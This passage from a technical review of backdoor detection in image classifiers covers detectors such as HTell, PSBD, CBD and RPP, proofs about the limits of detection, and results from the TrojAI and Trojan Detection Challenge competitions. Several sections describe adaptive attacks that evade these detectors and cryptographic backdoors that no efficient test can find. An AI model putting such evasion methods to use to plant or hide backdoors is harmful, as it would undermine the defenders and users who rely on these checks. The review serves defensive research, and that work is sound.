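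The most damaging adaptive attack prevents the backdoor from changing the head. Against it, HTell detected only 10.7% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the attack success rate rose slightly. Another attack, which keeps the head's weights similar across classes, reduced detection to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on GTSRB, and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

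Feeding random features to the last block of the backbone, rather than to the head, restored detection of the first attack to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on GTSRB. An attacker who expected this could try to protect that block too, but would then have fewer layers in which to store the backdoor.

DFBScanner, the detector in the companion paper, uses the final layer's weights and constant terms instead of the output probabilities. It combines several statistics because backdoors leave different traces. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target class's average weight was unremarkable but its constant term was the highest. DFBScanner detected 97.17% of backdoored models, flagged 0.95% of clean ones and took about a millisecond per model. It depends on changes to the final layer even more directly than HTell does, so a backdoor confined to earlier layers should be hard for it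 to detect.

### Switching neurons off

A developer with a suspect training set can use a model's bias to find the poisoned images in it. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues do this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons and is normally used during training to reduce overfitting. They train the model without dropout, then apply it when the finished model classifies its own training images.

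The first approach ran each image through the classifier several times with dropout and measured how much the confidence in the top class varied. A trigger is easy to learn, so poisoned images were expected to vary least. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, this worked for BadNets. For WaNet, confidence sometimes varied as much for poisoned images as for clean ones, or more.

They then counted how often dropout changes the predicted class, which they call a prediction shift:

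shift ratio = number of changed predictions / (number of images × number of runs)

The ratio is the number of changed predictions divided by the total number of predictions, so 2,400 changes across three runs on each of 1,000 images give a ratio of 0.8. In both the BadNets and WaNet models, at some dropout rate, the ratio was about 0.8 for clean images and close to zero for poisoned ones. Almost all the clean images whose predicted class changed moved to the target class.

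The detector, PSBD, works with probabilities instead of counting changed labels. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Choose a dropout rate that separates stable from unstable predictions.
3. Compute each training image's probabilities with dropout off, and again over several runs with dropout on.
4. Measure how far the probabilities move, and flag the images that move least.

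For example, a clean image's confidence might drop from 0.98 to an average of 0.10, while a poisoned image's might drop only from 0.99 to 0.95. The developer also needs a small set of clean, unlabeled images to judge how much confidence normally changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this set had 2,500 images.

Li and colleagues report that PSBD finds poisoned training images better than mainstream methods. Their explanation is "neuron bias", meaning that training leaves some paths through the network biased towards a certain class. When dropout removes the features that identify a clean image, these paths determine the prediction. In their example, the last feature maps of a clean image and a poisoned one looked very different without dropout and almost identical with it.

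The trigger may survive dropout, which would explain why poisoned images keep their label. Alternatively, the model may fall back on the target class, which is the label these images already have. Clean images of the target class would then also keep their label and could cause false alarms.

Neuron bias also occurs in models without backdoors. In one such model, about 60% of the clean images that changed class moved to the same class. On Tiny ImageNet, clean images in backdoored models moved mostly to a class other than the target. PSBD can still work as long as poisoned images move less than clean ones. But because the class that attracts most images is not always the attacker's target, a buyer who used ProP or HTell to identify the target could find the result ambiguous.

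### Making a model forget its clean images

Other researchers use further training to enlarge the difference between clean and poisoned images. *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting* (Yan and You, May 2026) describes a method that makes a backdoored model unlearn ordinary images while it still responds to the trigger. Like STRIP, the method uses entropy, but it does not blend images.

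The developer trains a model on the suspect data and then briefly trains it to give high-entropy predictions for a small trusted set, equal in size to 2–5% of the data. The 10–20% of suspect images with the highest entropy are now probably clean, so the developer adds them to the trusted set. The developer then trains the model for longer, pushing the entropy of this larger set towards its maximum while continuing ordinary training on the remaining images. Finally, the developer divides all the images into two clusters by entropy and removes the low-entropy cluster.

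Most clean images still receive ordinary training, so the method depends on forgetting that spreads to them through the features they share with the trusted images. Yan and You argue that the link between trigger and target class is more rigid and resists this forgetting.

On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the method detected an average of 99.28% of poisoned images over four attacks and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. WaNet was the hardest to detect. The method found 97.32% of its poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.24% of clean ones, so it missed about 67 of 2,500 poisoned images and discarded about 114 clean ones. IBD-PSC discarded far more clean images when Hou and colleagues used it to clean training sets. A new model trained on the remaining images had an attack success rate of 0.3% for WaNet and an average of 0.7% over seven attacks.

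Lower poisoning rates hardly affected the results. At 1%, the method still found 98.5% of the images with the clean-label sine wave and 99.4% of the blended ones. With very few trusted images, however, detection of the blended trigger fell to about 93%. High poisoning rates can also cause problems because some poisoned images end up in the enlarged trusted set. When 20% of the data carried the blended trigger and 30% of the images were added to that set, the retrained model's attack success rate was 2.57%. The method cannot detect a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights, since the training data then contains no poisoned images.

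## 2022–2026: Detection guarantees and proofs of their limits

The evidence for detectors from STRIP to HTell is their measured error rates, which may not hold for new triggers. From 2022, several groups worked on proofs instead. Some proved that a detector stays below a chosen false alarm rate or catches every attack of a certain kind, while others proved that some backdoors escape detection whatever test the defender uses.

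### Ranking a new score among clean ones

A limit on false alarms is the easier guarantee to prove because it concerns only clean cases. The usual method is conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from cases known to be clean.

Suppose a defender scores 19 clean images with a detector that gives suspicious images higher scores. If a new image is also clean and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so flagging an image only when it outranks all 19 gives a false rejection rate of 5%. This argument works for any score and does not need the assumption, made in the first version of STRIP, that scores follow a normal distribution.

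The 5% false rejection rate is an average over all the sets of 19 images the defender might have drawn. The defender has only one set, and its rate may be higher. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 scores are among the lowest 90% of clean scores, which would make the true false rejection rate higher than 10%.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, guard against this with a stricter threshold. The defender chooses a maximum false rejection rate α and a small risk δ that the true rate will exceed it. With n clean images, the threshold is the score that only this share of them exceeds:

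α − √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With 1,000 clean images and both α and δ set to 5%, the share is 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.007, so the framework flags a new image only if it scores higher than all but seven of the 1,000. For a maximum rate of 1%, the expression is negative, so the theorem no longer applies. The defender would need more than 18,400 clean images to get that guarantee.

The guarantee also fails if the new images come from a different source, such as a replacement camera. It does not ensure that the detector catches anything, since a detector that gave images random scores would also satisfy it.

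### The best possible test for a single image

A defender must know something about triggered images to prove anything about how well a detector catches them. If the defender knows the distributions of both clean and triggered images, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test that catches the most triggered images at a given false rejection rate. This test compares how probable an image is under each distribution.

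Xian and colleagues worked out this test for a much simplified case. They assume that clean inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread, that the model is a linear classifier with two classes, and that the trigger adds the same change γ to every input. The defender knows the length of γ but not its direction. Under these assumptions, only one trigger fits a given backdoored classifier that meets the attacker's goal, so the defender can work out the trigger from the classifier. The best score for an input z is then proportional to

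exp[zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ)]

where Σ describes the spread of the clean inputs. The first term measures the distance from the centre of the clean inputs, and the second measures the distance from the centre of the triggered ones. In one dimension, with a variance of 1 and a trigger of 3, the exponent is z² − (z − 3)² = 6z − 9. An input at 0 gets −9 and an input at 3 gets +9.

Nobody can compute this score for a real network, because the trigger and data distribution are unknown. The practical version keeps only the first term. It measures how far an image's features in a late hidden layer lie from the average of the clean images, allowing for how those features normally vary together. It therefore needs access to the hidden layer, and the proof that the full test is the best possible doesn't apply to it.

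In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.92 for all ten attacks. It scored 0.93 for WaNet and 0.97 for ISSBA, compared with 0.39 and 0.68 for STRIP. On GTSRB, its AUROC fell to 0.76 for the clean-label sine wave attack and 0.71 for the source-specific attack TaCT. The measured false rejection rates on both datasets closely followed the theoretical limit.

### Local dominant probability

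A conformal threshold can also apply to whole models. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, combined one with a condition under which their detector is certain to catch an attack. They call the result the first certified backdoor detector. (Xian and colleagues also abbreviate their framework as CBD, but the two methods are unrelated.)

Like ProP, CBD adds random noise and looks for a class that wins too often. It adds the noise to clean images, however, and keeps it mild enough for the images to matter. The score, called the local dominant probability, takes four steps:

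1. For each of the K classes, pick one image that the model assigns to that class.
2. Make many noisy copies of each image (1,024 in the experiments) and record the share that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images, class by class.
4. Take the largest average.

In symbols, with x₁ to x_K as the images and ε as the noise, the score is the largest value over all classes k of

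[P(f(x₁ + ε) = k) + … + P(f(x_K + ε) = k)] / K

For example, suppose a model with four classes is tested on one image from each class. If the model is clean, it might assign 97% of each image's noisy copies to the image's original class and 1% to each of the others. Every class then averages 0.25, the lowest score possible with four classes. If the model has a backdoor whose target is the fourth class, it might assign 40% of the noisy copies of each of the first three images to the target, along with all the copies of the fourth image. The target's average is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

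A trigger has this effect if it is faint and still works when noise is added to the image. The model then assigns a whole region around each triggered image to the target class. Since a faint trigger changes the image only slightly, this region overlaps the area around the clean original, and some noisy copies of the original fall inside it.

Each probability in the score is the share of predictions under noise that give a particular label, so the suspect model only has to return labels, not probabilities. Testing a ten-class model takes 10,240 queries.

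### Setting the alarm with clean models

To learn what scores are normal, the defender trains shadow models with the same architecture on a small clean dataset. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 of them for most datasets, using 5,000 images. Unlike MNTD, the method doesn't need backdoored shadow models. If r of the N shadow models score lower than the suspect model, the suspect's p-value is

p = 1 − (1 + r)/(N + 1)

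and CBD flags the model if p is at most 0.05. With 100 shadow models, the suspect must score higher than at least 95 of them.

Models trained on so few images sometimes have very high scores, which make the alarm too hard to trigger. The defender can therefore treat the m highest scores as outliers. In the formula, N becomes N − m, and r cannot exceed N − m. With 20 outliers, the suspect only has to score higher than 76 of the 100 shadow models.

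This adjustment considerably weakens the guarantee on false alarms, raising the average theoretical limit on the false positive rate from 5.9% to 24.8% with 20 outliers. Both limits assume that shadow models tend to score higher than clean models trained on full datasets, which was true on all four datasets that Xiang and colleagues examined. The actual rates should therefore usually be lower than the limits.

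### When CBD is certain to raise the alarm

The condition for certain detection depends on how strongly the trigger changes the image and how well it survives noise. Let Δ be the length of the change in the image that the trigger alters most. Let π be the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still go to the target class, for the image where this share is lowest. Let s be the score that a model must exceed to set off the alarm. CBD is certain to detect the attack if

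Δ < σ × [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the area to its left.

The proof compares two overlapping sets of noisy images, one centred on the triggered image and the other on its clean original, a distance Δ away, where Δ is the length of the trigger. If a share π of the first set is classified as the target class, then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the second must be too. With σ = 1 and π = 0.9, this minimum is 61% for a trigger of length 1 and 24% for a trigger of length 2. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, CBD must catch the shorter trigger, because the target class's average over all K images is at least 0.61. It may or may not catch the longer one.

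A defender doesn't know the trigger, so nobody can check the condition for a particular suspect model. The certificate is useful in the other direction. If CBD passes a model, the model contains no backdoor that meets the condition. (Strictly, this holds for the exact score, which the 1,024 noisy copies only estimate.)

### Certified and measured detection rates

Xiang and colleagues first built 50 attacks per dataset with faint random patterns of length 0.75 or less. They then tried the BadNets square, a chessboard pattern and a blended pattern, with 20 models for each. Each table cell gives the share of backdoored models that CBD detected, followed by the share that met the condition that guarantees detection. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

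| Dataset | Faint random pattern | BadNets square | Chessboard | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% / 98% | 90% / 15% | 95% / 85% | 95% / 35% |
| SVHN | 100% / 84% | 95% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% / 98% | 75% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 40% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% / 40% | – | – | – |

CBD detected every attack in the first column that the theorem certified, as expected. The gap between the two figures is widest for BadNets on GTSRB, because BadNets uses a small patch that changes its pixels strongly, which makes the trigger long. These results use the outlier adjustment. CBD flagged no clean models on GTSRB or SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 6% in the first experiment and 25% in the second.

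The figures for the random patterns also somewhat overstate performance, because they come from the best of several noise levels and the researchers replaced any attack that succeeded less than 90% of the time. The other triggers were a fairer test because a fixed rule chose the noise level from the shadow models.

An unbalanced training set did not seem to explain the high scores. Adding 4,400 images of one class to a clean SVHN training set with 3,000 images per class left the average score almost unchanged, at 0.43 compared with 0.45.

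CBD could neither detect nor certify WaNet, whose slight warp doesn't survive noise. Xiang and colleagues argue that this fragility gives users another defence. When they classified 1,024 noisy copies of each image and took the majority label, WaNet's attack success rate fell quickly, with little loss of clean accuracy. But a user would have to run those extra queries for every image. The theorem doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

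### RPP and poisoned training images

CBD evaluates a trained model, whereas *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to provide a certificate for individual training images, even when some classes are much larger than others.

Class imbalance in the training data makes poisoning easier. On MNIST, with nine of the ten classes cut to a fraction of their size, relabelling 18 triggered images as the largest class was enough for an attack success rate above 95%. Imbalance also makes detectors flag more clean images by mistake. A model trained on imbalanced data tends to predict the largest class, so clean images may keep that label even after the defender alters them, which SCALE-UP treats as a sign of poisoning. With poisoned MNIST training sets, SCALE-UP flagged 17.5% of clean images when the class ratio was 2 to 1 and 84.3% when it was 100 to 1.

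RPP, short for "randomized probability perturbation", first trains a model on the whole suspect dataset. It then adds random noise to each training image and measures how far the output probabilities move:

score = average, over the noisy copies, of the largest change in any class's probability

Lin and colleagues score an image by averaging the largest change in any class's probability over three noisy copies. For example, if noise changes the probabilities of three classes from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), the largest change is 0.35. Poisoned images should have low scores because the trigger keeps the target class's probability steady.

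RPP also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but at the low end of the ranking. With 100 clean images and α = 5%, it flags every training image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest-scoring clean image. A new clean image has a 6 in 101 chance of scoring that low, so RPP should wrongly flag about 5.9% of clean images.

The table compares RPP with IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10. The first figure is the share of poisoned images found, and the second is the share of clean images flagged.

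| Largest to smallest class | Detector | BadNets | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 94.6% / 7.7% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| 1 to 1 | IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 98.6% / 8.7% | 95.6% / 7.3% |
| 100 to 1 | RPP | 100% / 9.2% | 52.2% / 11.1% | 70.3% / 24.9% |
| 100 to 1 | IBD-PSC | 85.4% / 12.0% | 58.8% / 19.5% | 63.4% / 20.3% |
| 200 to 1 | RPP | 83.3% / 14.3% | 57.1% / 10.6% | 56.8% / 23.3% |
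| 200 to 1 | IBD-PSC | 51.7% / 17.8% | 41.9% / 23.8% | 40.5% / 22.0% |

IBD-PSC found slightly more of the poisoned images than RPP when the classes were equal in size. RPP did better at a class imbalance of 200 to 1, although it still missed more than 40% of the ISSBA and WaNet images. Imbalance makes poisoned and clean images harder to tell apart because a model biased towards one class hardly reacts to noise. The threshold fell from about 0.5 with equal classes to about 0.001 at 200 to 1.

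RPP also did worse against attacks designed to evade it. One attack makes the poisoned images' probabilities less stable under noise. It reduced the share of those images that RPP found to 90% with equally sized classes and to 60% at an imbalance of 200 to 1. Another attack used fainter triggers and a higher poisoning rate. RPP found 99.7% of its poisoned images with equally sized classes but only 46.5% at 200 to 1.

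### Two problems with RPP's guarantees

Many of the false alarm rates are far above the promised 6%, reaching 29.6% in the BadNets tests on CIFAR-10. The random choice of 100 clean images cannot explain an excess this large, since it would typically shift the rate by only two or three percentage points.

Part of the cause may be that the clean images were balanced across classes while the training data were not. Matching the class proportions reduced false alarms at 100 to 1 from 9.2% to 3.8% for BadNets, but only from 24.9% to 23.0% for WaNet. Another likely cause is that the model was trained on the images being inspected but not on the clean images used to set the threshold. Networks tend to make more confident predictions on images they were trained on, so clean training images may have lower scores than other clean images. The ranking argument fails if the two groups differ in this way.

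The certificate itself has a more basic problem. According to the theorem, RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the trigger's length is at least

σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where p is the model's probability for the target class on the triggered image, ζ is an upper limit on the image's score, and q is an upper limit on how often noisy copies of the clean original go to the target class. But the published proof starts from a low score and concludes that the trigger must be at least this long. It does not show that a long trigger produces a low score.

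The proof identifies triggers that RPP must miss, not triggers that it must catch. For example, with σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.05 and an alarm threshold of 0.5, the inequality in the proof shows that a trigger of length 0.8 has a score of at least 0.79, so RPP misses it. For a trigger of length 3, it shows only that the score is at least 0.08, so RPP could either catch or miss it. The "certified" rates of 90.4–99.9% on CIFAR-10 are therefore best read as measured detection rates for BadNets.

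### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a detector could work without any assumptions about the attack. They describe model-level detection as deciding whether all N training examples come from a clean distribution or some come from a distribution chosen by the attacker. The two hypotheses are equally likely, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. A universal detector would have to keep its error rate below some threshold α, itself less than 50%, for every pair of clean and attacker's distributions.

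Pichler and colleagues require the two distributions to be very different. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples, must be at least 1 − β. Pichler and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their numerical results, so someone who knew both distributions would recognise almost any poisoned example.

They also give the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, which a real defender doesn't have. If this detector fails, a buyer who has only the model and some clean images must also fail.

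Detection can fail even when the clean and poisoned distributions are far apart. Suppose clean training examples are drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000,000, while an attacker secretly picks 1,000 of those numbers at random and draws the training data only from them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999. Yet ten of the attacker's examples will probably be ten different numbers scattered across the range, just as ten clean examples would be. Without the secret list, a defender can detect the attack only by noticing that numbers repeat too soon, which takes many more examples.

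For a finite number of possible examples |X|, which the paper calls the alphabet size, the theorem gives the minimum size of the training set:

N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) × ln(1/(2α))]

With a million possible examples, β = 0.001 and a permitted error rate of 10%, the number of training examples N must be at least 40. This minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples, |X|. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images and the minimum is about 10⁹⁴² training examples. For CIFAR-10, it is about 10³⁶⁹⁷. If the set of possible examples is infinite, no universal detector can do better than guessing. The formula does not include the number of additional clean images the defender has, so collecting more of them doesn't lower the minimum.

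Pichler and colleagues extend the result to single images. They also prove that universal detection is possible when the alphabet, the set of possible examples, is small. With ten possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, about 26,500 training examples would be enough for an error rate of 10%.

### How much the impossibility result rules out

The theorem covers every clean distribution and every arrangement of pixels, including those that look like television static, but real photographs are only a tiny fraction of these arrangements. The worst-case attack may also be useless in practice, since its secret list of numbers gives an attacker nothing to put on a road sign. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that makes no assumptions, but not one that looks for patches on photographs. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings, and three of them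 helped develop the 2023 method that pastes parts of one image onto another.

They still conclude that, in practice, every detector has to make assumptions, which leaves it open to adaptive attacks. In a small demonstration, their detector checked whether two-dimensional training data had the right distribution along one direction. They poisoned half of the 150 examples without changing this distribution, but the poisoning moved the classifier's decision boundary. The detector's p-value was 0.24, so it did not flag the data.

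They also object that almost all studies test defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The hypothesis-testing result leaves open whether anyone can build a usable backdoor that escapes every detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can build one if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can change the model's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

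Their first result applies to any classifier that the defender can only query. Without the secret key, the defender cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so the two models are equally accurate on any test set the defender can assemble. Seeing some triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Much of internet security depends on them.

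The second result is stronger because the defender may inspect all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that applies randomly chosen wave functions to the input and learns how to combine the results. The proof for this method assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. Researchers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

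The attacker in these proofs controls training, as a dishonest cloud provider would. Goldwasser and colleagues think a defender with full access could probably detect data poisoning, and they cite the spectral signatures reported in 2018 as the reason.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues extend the idea to modern image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), but they conjecture rather than prove that their backdoor is undetectable.

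### Why the guarantees and the impossibility proofs are compatible

CBD's certificate covers every attack that meets a stated condition. Pichler and colleagues show that every detector fails on some combination of data and attack. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors escape every efficient detector. These claims would conflict only if a backdoor that must escape detection also met CBD's condition.

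If the cryptographic assumption holds, the black-box backdoors cannot meet CBD's condition for guaranteed detection. CBD needs only predicted labels from a manageable number of queries, so it is one of the efficient tests that, according to the proof, cannot tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. But CBD would always flag a backdoored model that met the condition, while flagging few honestly trained ones. The backdoor's trigger must therefore be too long or too easily disrupted by noise to meet the condition.

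The conformal guarantee is also compatible with the impossibility results, because it limits only false alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every backdoor. When half of the models are backdoored, its error rate is 50%, which is exactly what Pichler and colleagues' result allows.

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to every input before classification, much like the majority vote that weakened WaNet. The defence works if the user knows how much a trigger can change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and the noise needed to counter that change may make the classifier useless on clean images.

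## 2020–2026: How detectors did in independent tests

A detector's designers usually choose the attacks, networks and thresholds for its first tests. Other groups have often obtained worse results, as with SCALE-UP and MM-BD. Two public competitions kept the test models hidden from the detectors' developers. The larger was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and began in 2020. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

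### TrojAI's hidden models

For each detection round, testers at NIST and partner institutions trained a large collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted software, which NIST ran on the secret models without a network connection, so nobody could inspect a difficult model by hand. A second secret set let the testers check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

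The testers built 19,264 models, including language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. The five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers used 6,479 of them. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC of three teams' trigger inversion methods. A dash marks a round without a published score.

| Round | Published models | Secret test models | Second secret set | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
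|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The two leading teams, Purdue and SRI, were about equally good. Most of the gaps between their scores are small enough to be due to chance, which typically shifts such scores by about 0.03 with 100 test models and 0.02 with 288.

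In the early rounds, the testers made images by pasting an object, such as a traffic sign, onto a street photograph. They trained each network from a different random starting point, so the weights of any two models had little in common. The 2022 round included ResNets and vision transformers that sorted street signs into 10 to 120 classes.

The basic trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Some triggers worked on every class, and others only on one source class, in one part of the image or in one colour. For triggers limited to one source class, the testers also put the polygon on images of other classes and kept the correct labels, which taught the model to ignore it there. Other triggers were Instagram-style filters that changed the colour of the whole picture, which is a problem for detectors that look for a small patch. A model could contain up to four triggers.

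At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gives a 50% chance of a backdoor scores 0.69. Indiana's method scored 6.19 in August 2020, even though it ranked models better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. Its probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1 for some models it got wrong. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, and the programme later switched to AUROC as its main measure. AUROC does not require well-calibrated probabilities, but a buyer still has to choose a threshold for flagging models.

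### What the two main strategies reveal about outputs

Reese and colleagues identify weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. In weight analysis, the defender computes statistics such as the mean or norm of each layer's weights and trains a classifier on them to separate clean from backdoored models. This is fast and requires no images, but it works best on small models and with reference models for comparison. In a network much larger than its task requires, the changes caused by a backdoor are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weights.

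Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse, was arguably the most successful strategy in the competition, especially as models grew. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds across all types of models. However, it takes much more computation than weight analysis, assumes a small, consistent trigger, and can perform poorly when several triggers share a target class.

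The teams had the complete models and no reason to restrict themselves to outputs, so these results do not show that output probabilities are uninformative. Trigger inversion uses the output probabilities, but its search normally also requires access to the weights. Its success in TrojAI therefore supports using probabilities with white-box access, but provides little evidence about probabilities alone.

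The programme produced some input-level detectors that work from outputs. DUBIOUS and DBMAP, both from the company Peraton, alter clean images in many ways and record statistics of the logits to learn the model's normal range of responses. They reject a new image if the model's responses to it fall too far outside that range. The detectors became more accurate when their developers assumed a certain kind of trigger, such as a colour filter instead of a polygon, but a defender rarely knows which kind to expect. A team at Boston University screened images with a dropout test similar to PSBD's. Reese and colleagues describe these methods but give no error rates.

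PSMA, an input-level detector from SRI, reads a model's inner activations. SRI trained it on the 288 published models of the 2022 round. PSMA was correct on 81% of images with one reference image for comparison, and on 90% with 300. It needs white-box access and a large collection of backdoored models to learn from, so its accuracy doesn't indicate what a black-box user could achieve.

### Outputs against weights in one competition

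A smaller competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, allows a more direct comparison. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 3,000 networks for its main detection task (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). Half had backdoors, triggered by either a patch or a blended pattern. The networks classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB.

The organisers deliberately made these backdoors hard to detect. They started from clean networks, trained them further to respond to the trigger and penalised differences from clean networks. They also trained the networks to behave normally when shown a slightly wrong trigger, which makes searching for the trigger harder.

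In a separate contest, entrants built backdoored MNIST models to evade three existing detectors while keeping the attack success rate above 97%. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.941 on ordinary backdoors, which the most evasive entry reduced to 0.493. The organisers then used the second-placed entry's method to build 1,000 networks for a final detection round, again with backdoors in half of them. The table gives the AUROC in both detection rounds.

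| Detector | What it examines | Main round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-placed entry | Mainly weights | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Patterns that produce each class | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | Outputs for learned probe images | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | Effects of stimulating inner neurons | 0.629 | 0.490 |

MNTD's result is the most relevant to output probabilities. It did well on patches and blended triggers in its developers' first tests but failed completely in the final round. Three of those developers helped organise the competition, so rivalry or unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failure. In the evasion contest, the organisers trained MNTD on the evasive models themselves, but it still did no better than chance against the best entries.

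Exness, the team that won the main round, calculated simple statistics from each layer's weights and fed them to a small classifier. A team from Indiana University fed the weights directly to a larger network and got a perfect score in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be difficult to plant without leaving a large mark on the weights.

The detectors may have earned their near-perfect scores partly by learning traces of the training recipe, which the published and secret networks shared. Each backdoored network also had extra training from a clean starting point, and its weights may partly reveal that training instead of the trigger. The competition shows that a backdoor can be detected from a network's weights even when MNTD can't detect it from the outputs it tests, but it doesn't show that the winning detectors would work on another attacker's models.

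### Detectors that did not carry over

TrojAI's testers ran the detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from all three rounds. Although every round used image classification, detectors often did much worse outside their own round. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. SRI's February detectors also did poorly on the earlier rounds. The Purdue team improved over time, and some of its February detectors were also good on the August models and passable on the December ones.

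The testers call this over-specialisation and distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises the published models. The February 2021 round also had clear examples of overfitting. After a poor first attempt, the Purdue team submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models and poorly on both secret sets. Its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, and reached the programme's target for the round. Scores on the two secret sets were similar, so the teams had apparently not learned much about the first set by submitting repeatedly.

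In later rounds, the programme published fewer models for training detectors, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that did not need many.

Overfitting makes it hard to know what a probability signature measures. A detector trained on models labelled clean or backdoored will use any difference between the two groups, including differences in accuracy or training that have nothing to do with a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary classification errors were a serious source of confusion. If a poorly trained network often mistakes one sign for another, its probabilities can resemble those of a network with a backdoor for that pair of signs. A simple threshold can overfit too, because its developers choose it to separate the models they have.

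### Shortcuts in clean models

Sometimes a clean model contains something that behaves like a backdoor, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan". Their example is a model that learned to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training images always stood on grass. An attacker who discovers this shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger.

If adding grass to pictures of other animals made the model answer "cow", the grass would affect the probabilities as a trigger does. The probability of "cow" would stay high while the rest of the picture changed, so STRIP could measure low entropy. A search for the widest margin could also single out the cow class. The PSBD experiments showed that dropout can also push a clean model's predictions towards one class. All of these detectors measure how strongly something pulls the model towards a class, but not whether an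 attacker caused it.

ODSCAN, the Purdue team's detector for models that locate objects in pictures, could not separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses by success rate alone. Its developers found that a patch optimised against a clean model could succeed more than 50% of the time. The triggers that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50–70% of the time, because the search seldom finds the exact trigger. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence. With both measures, it averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

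TrojAI's testers tried to keep such weaknesses out of their models by training them to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. This training makes planted triggers stand out more. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to add filters to remove them. Models from ordinary developers, who may not take these precautions, could well cause more false alarms.

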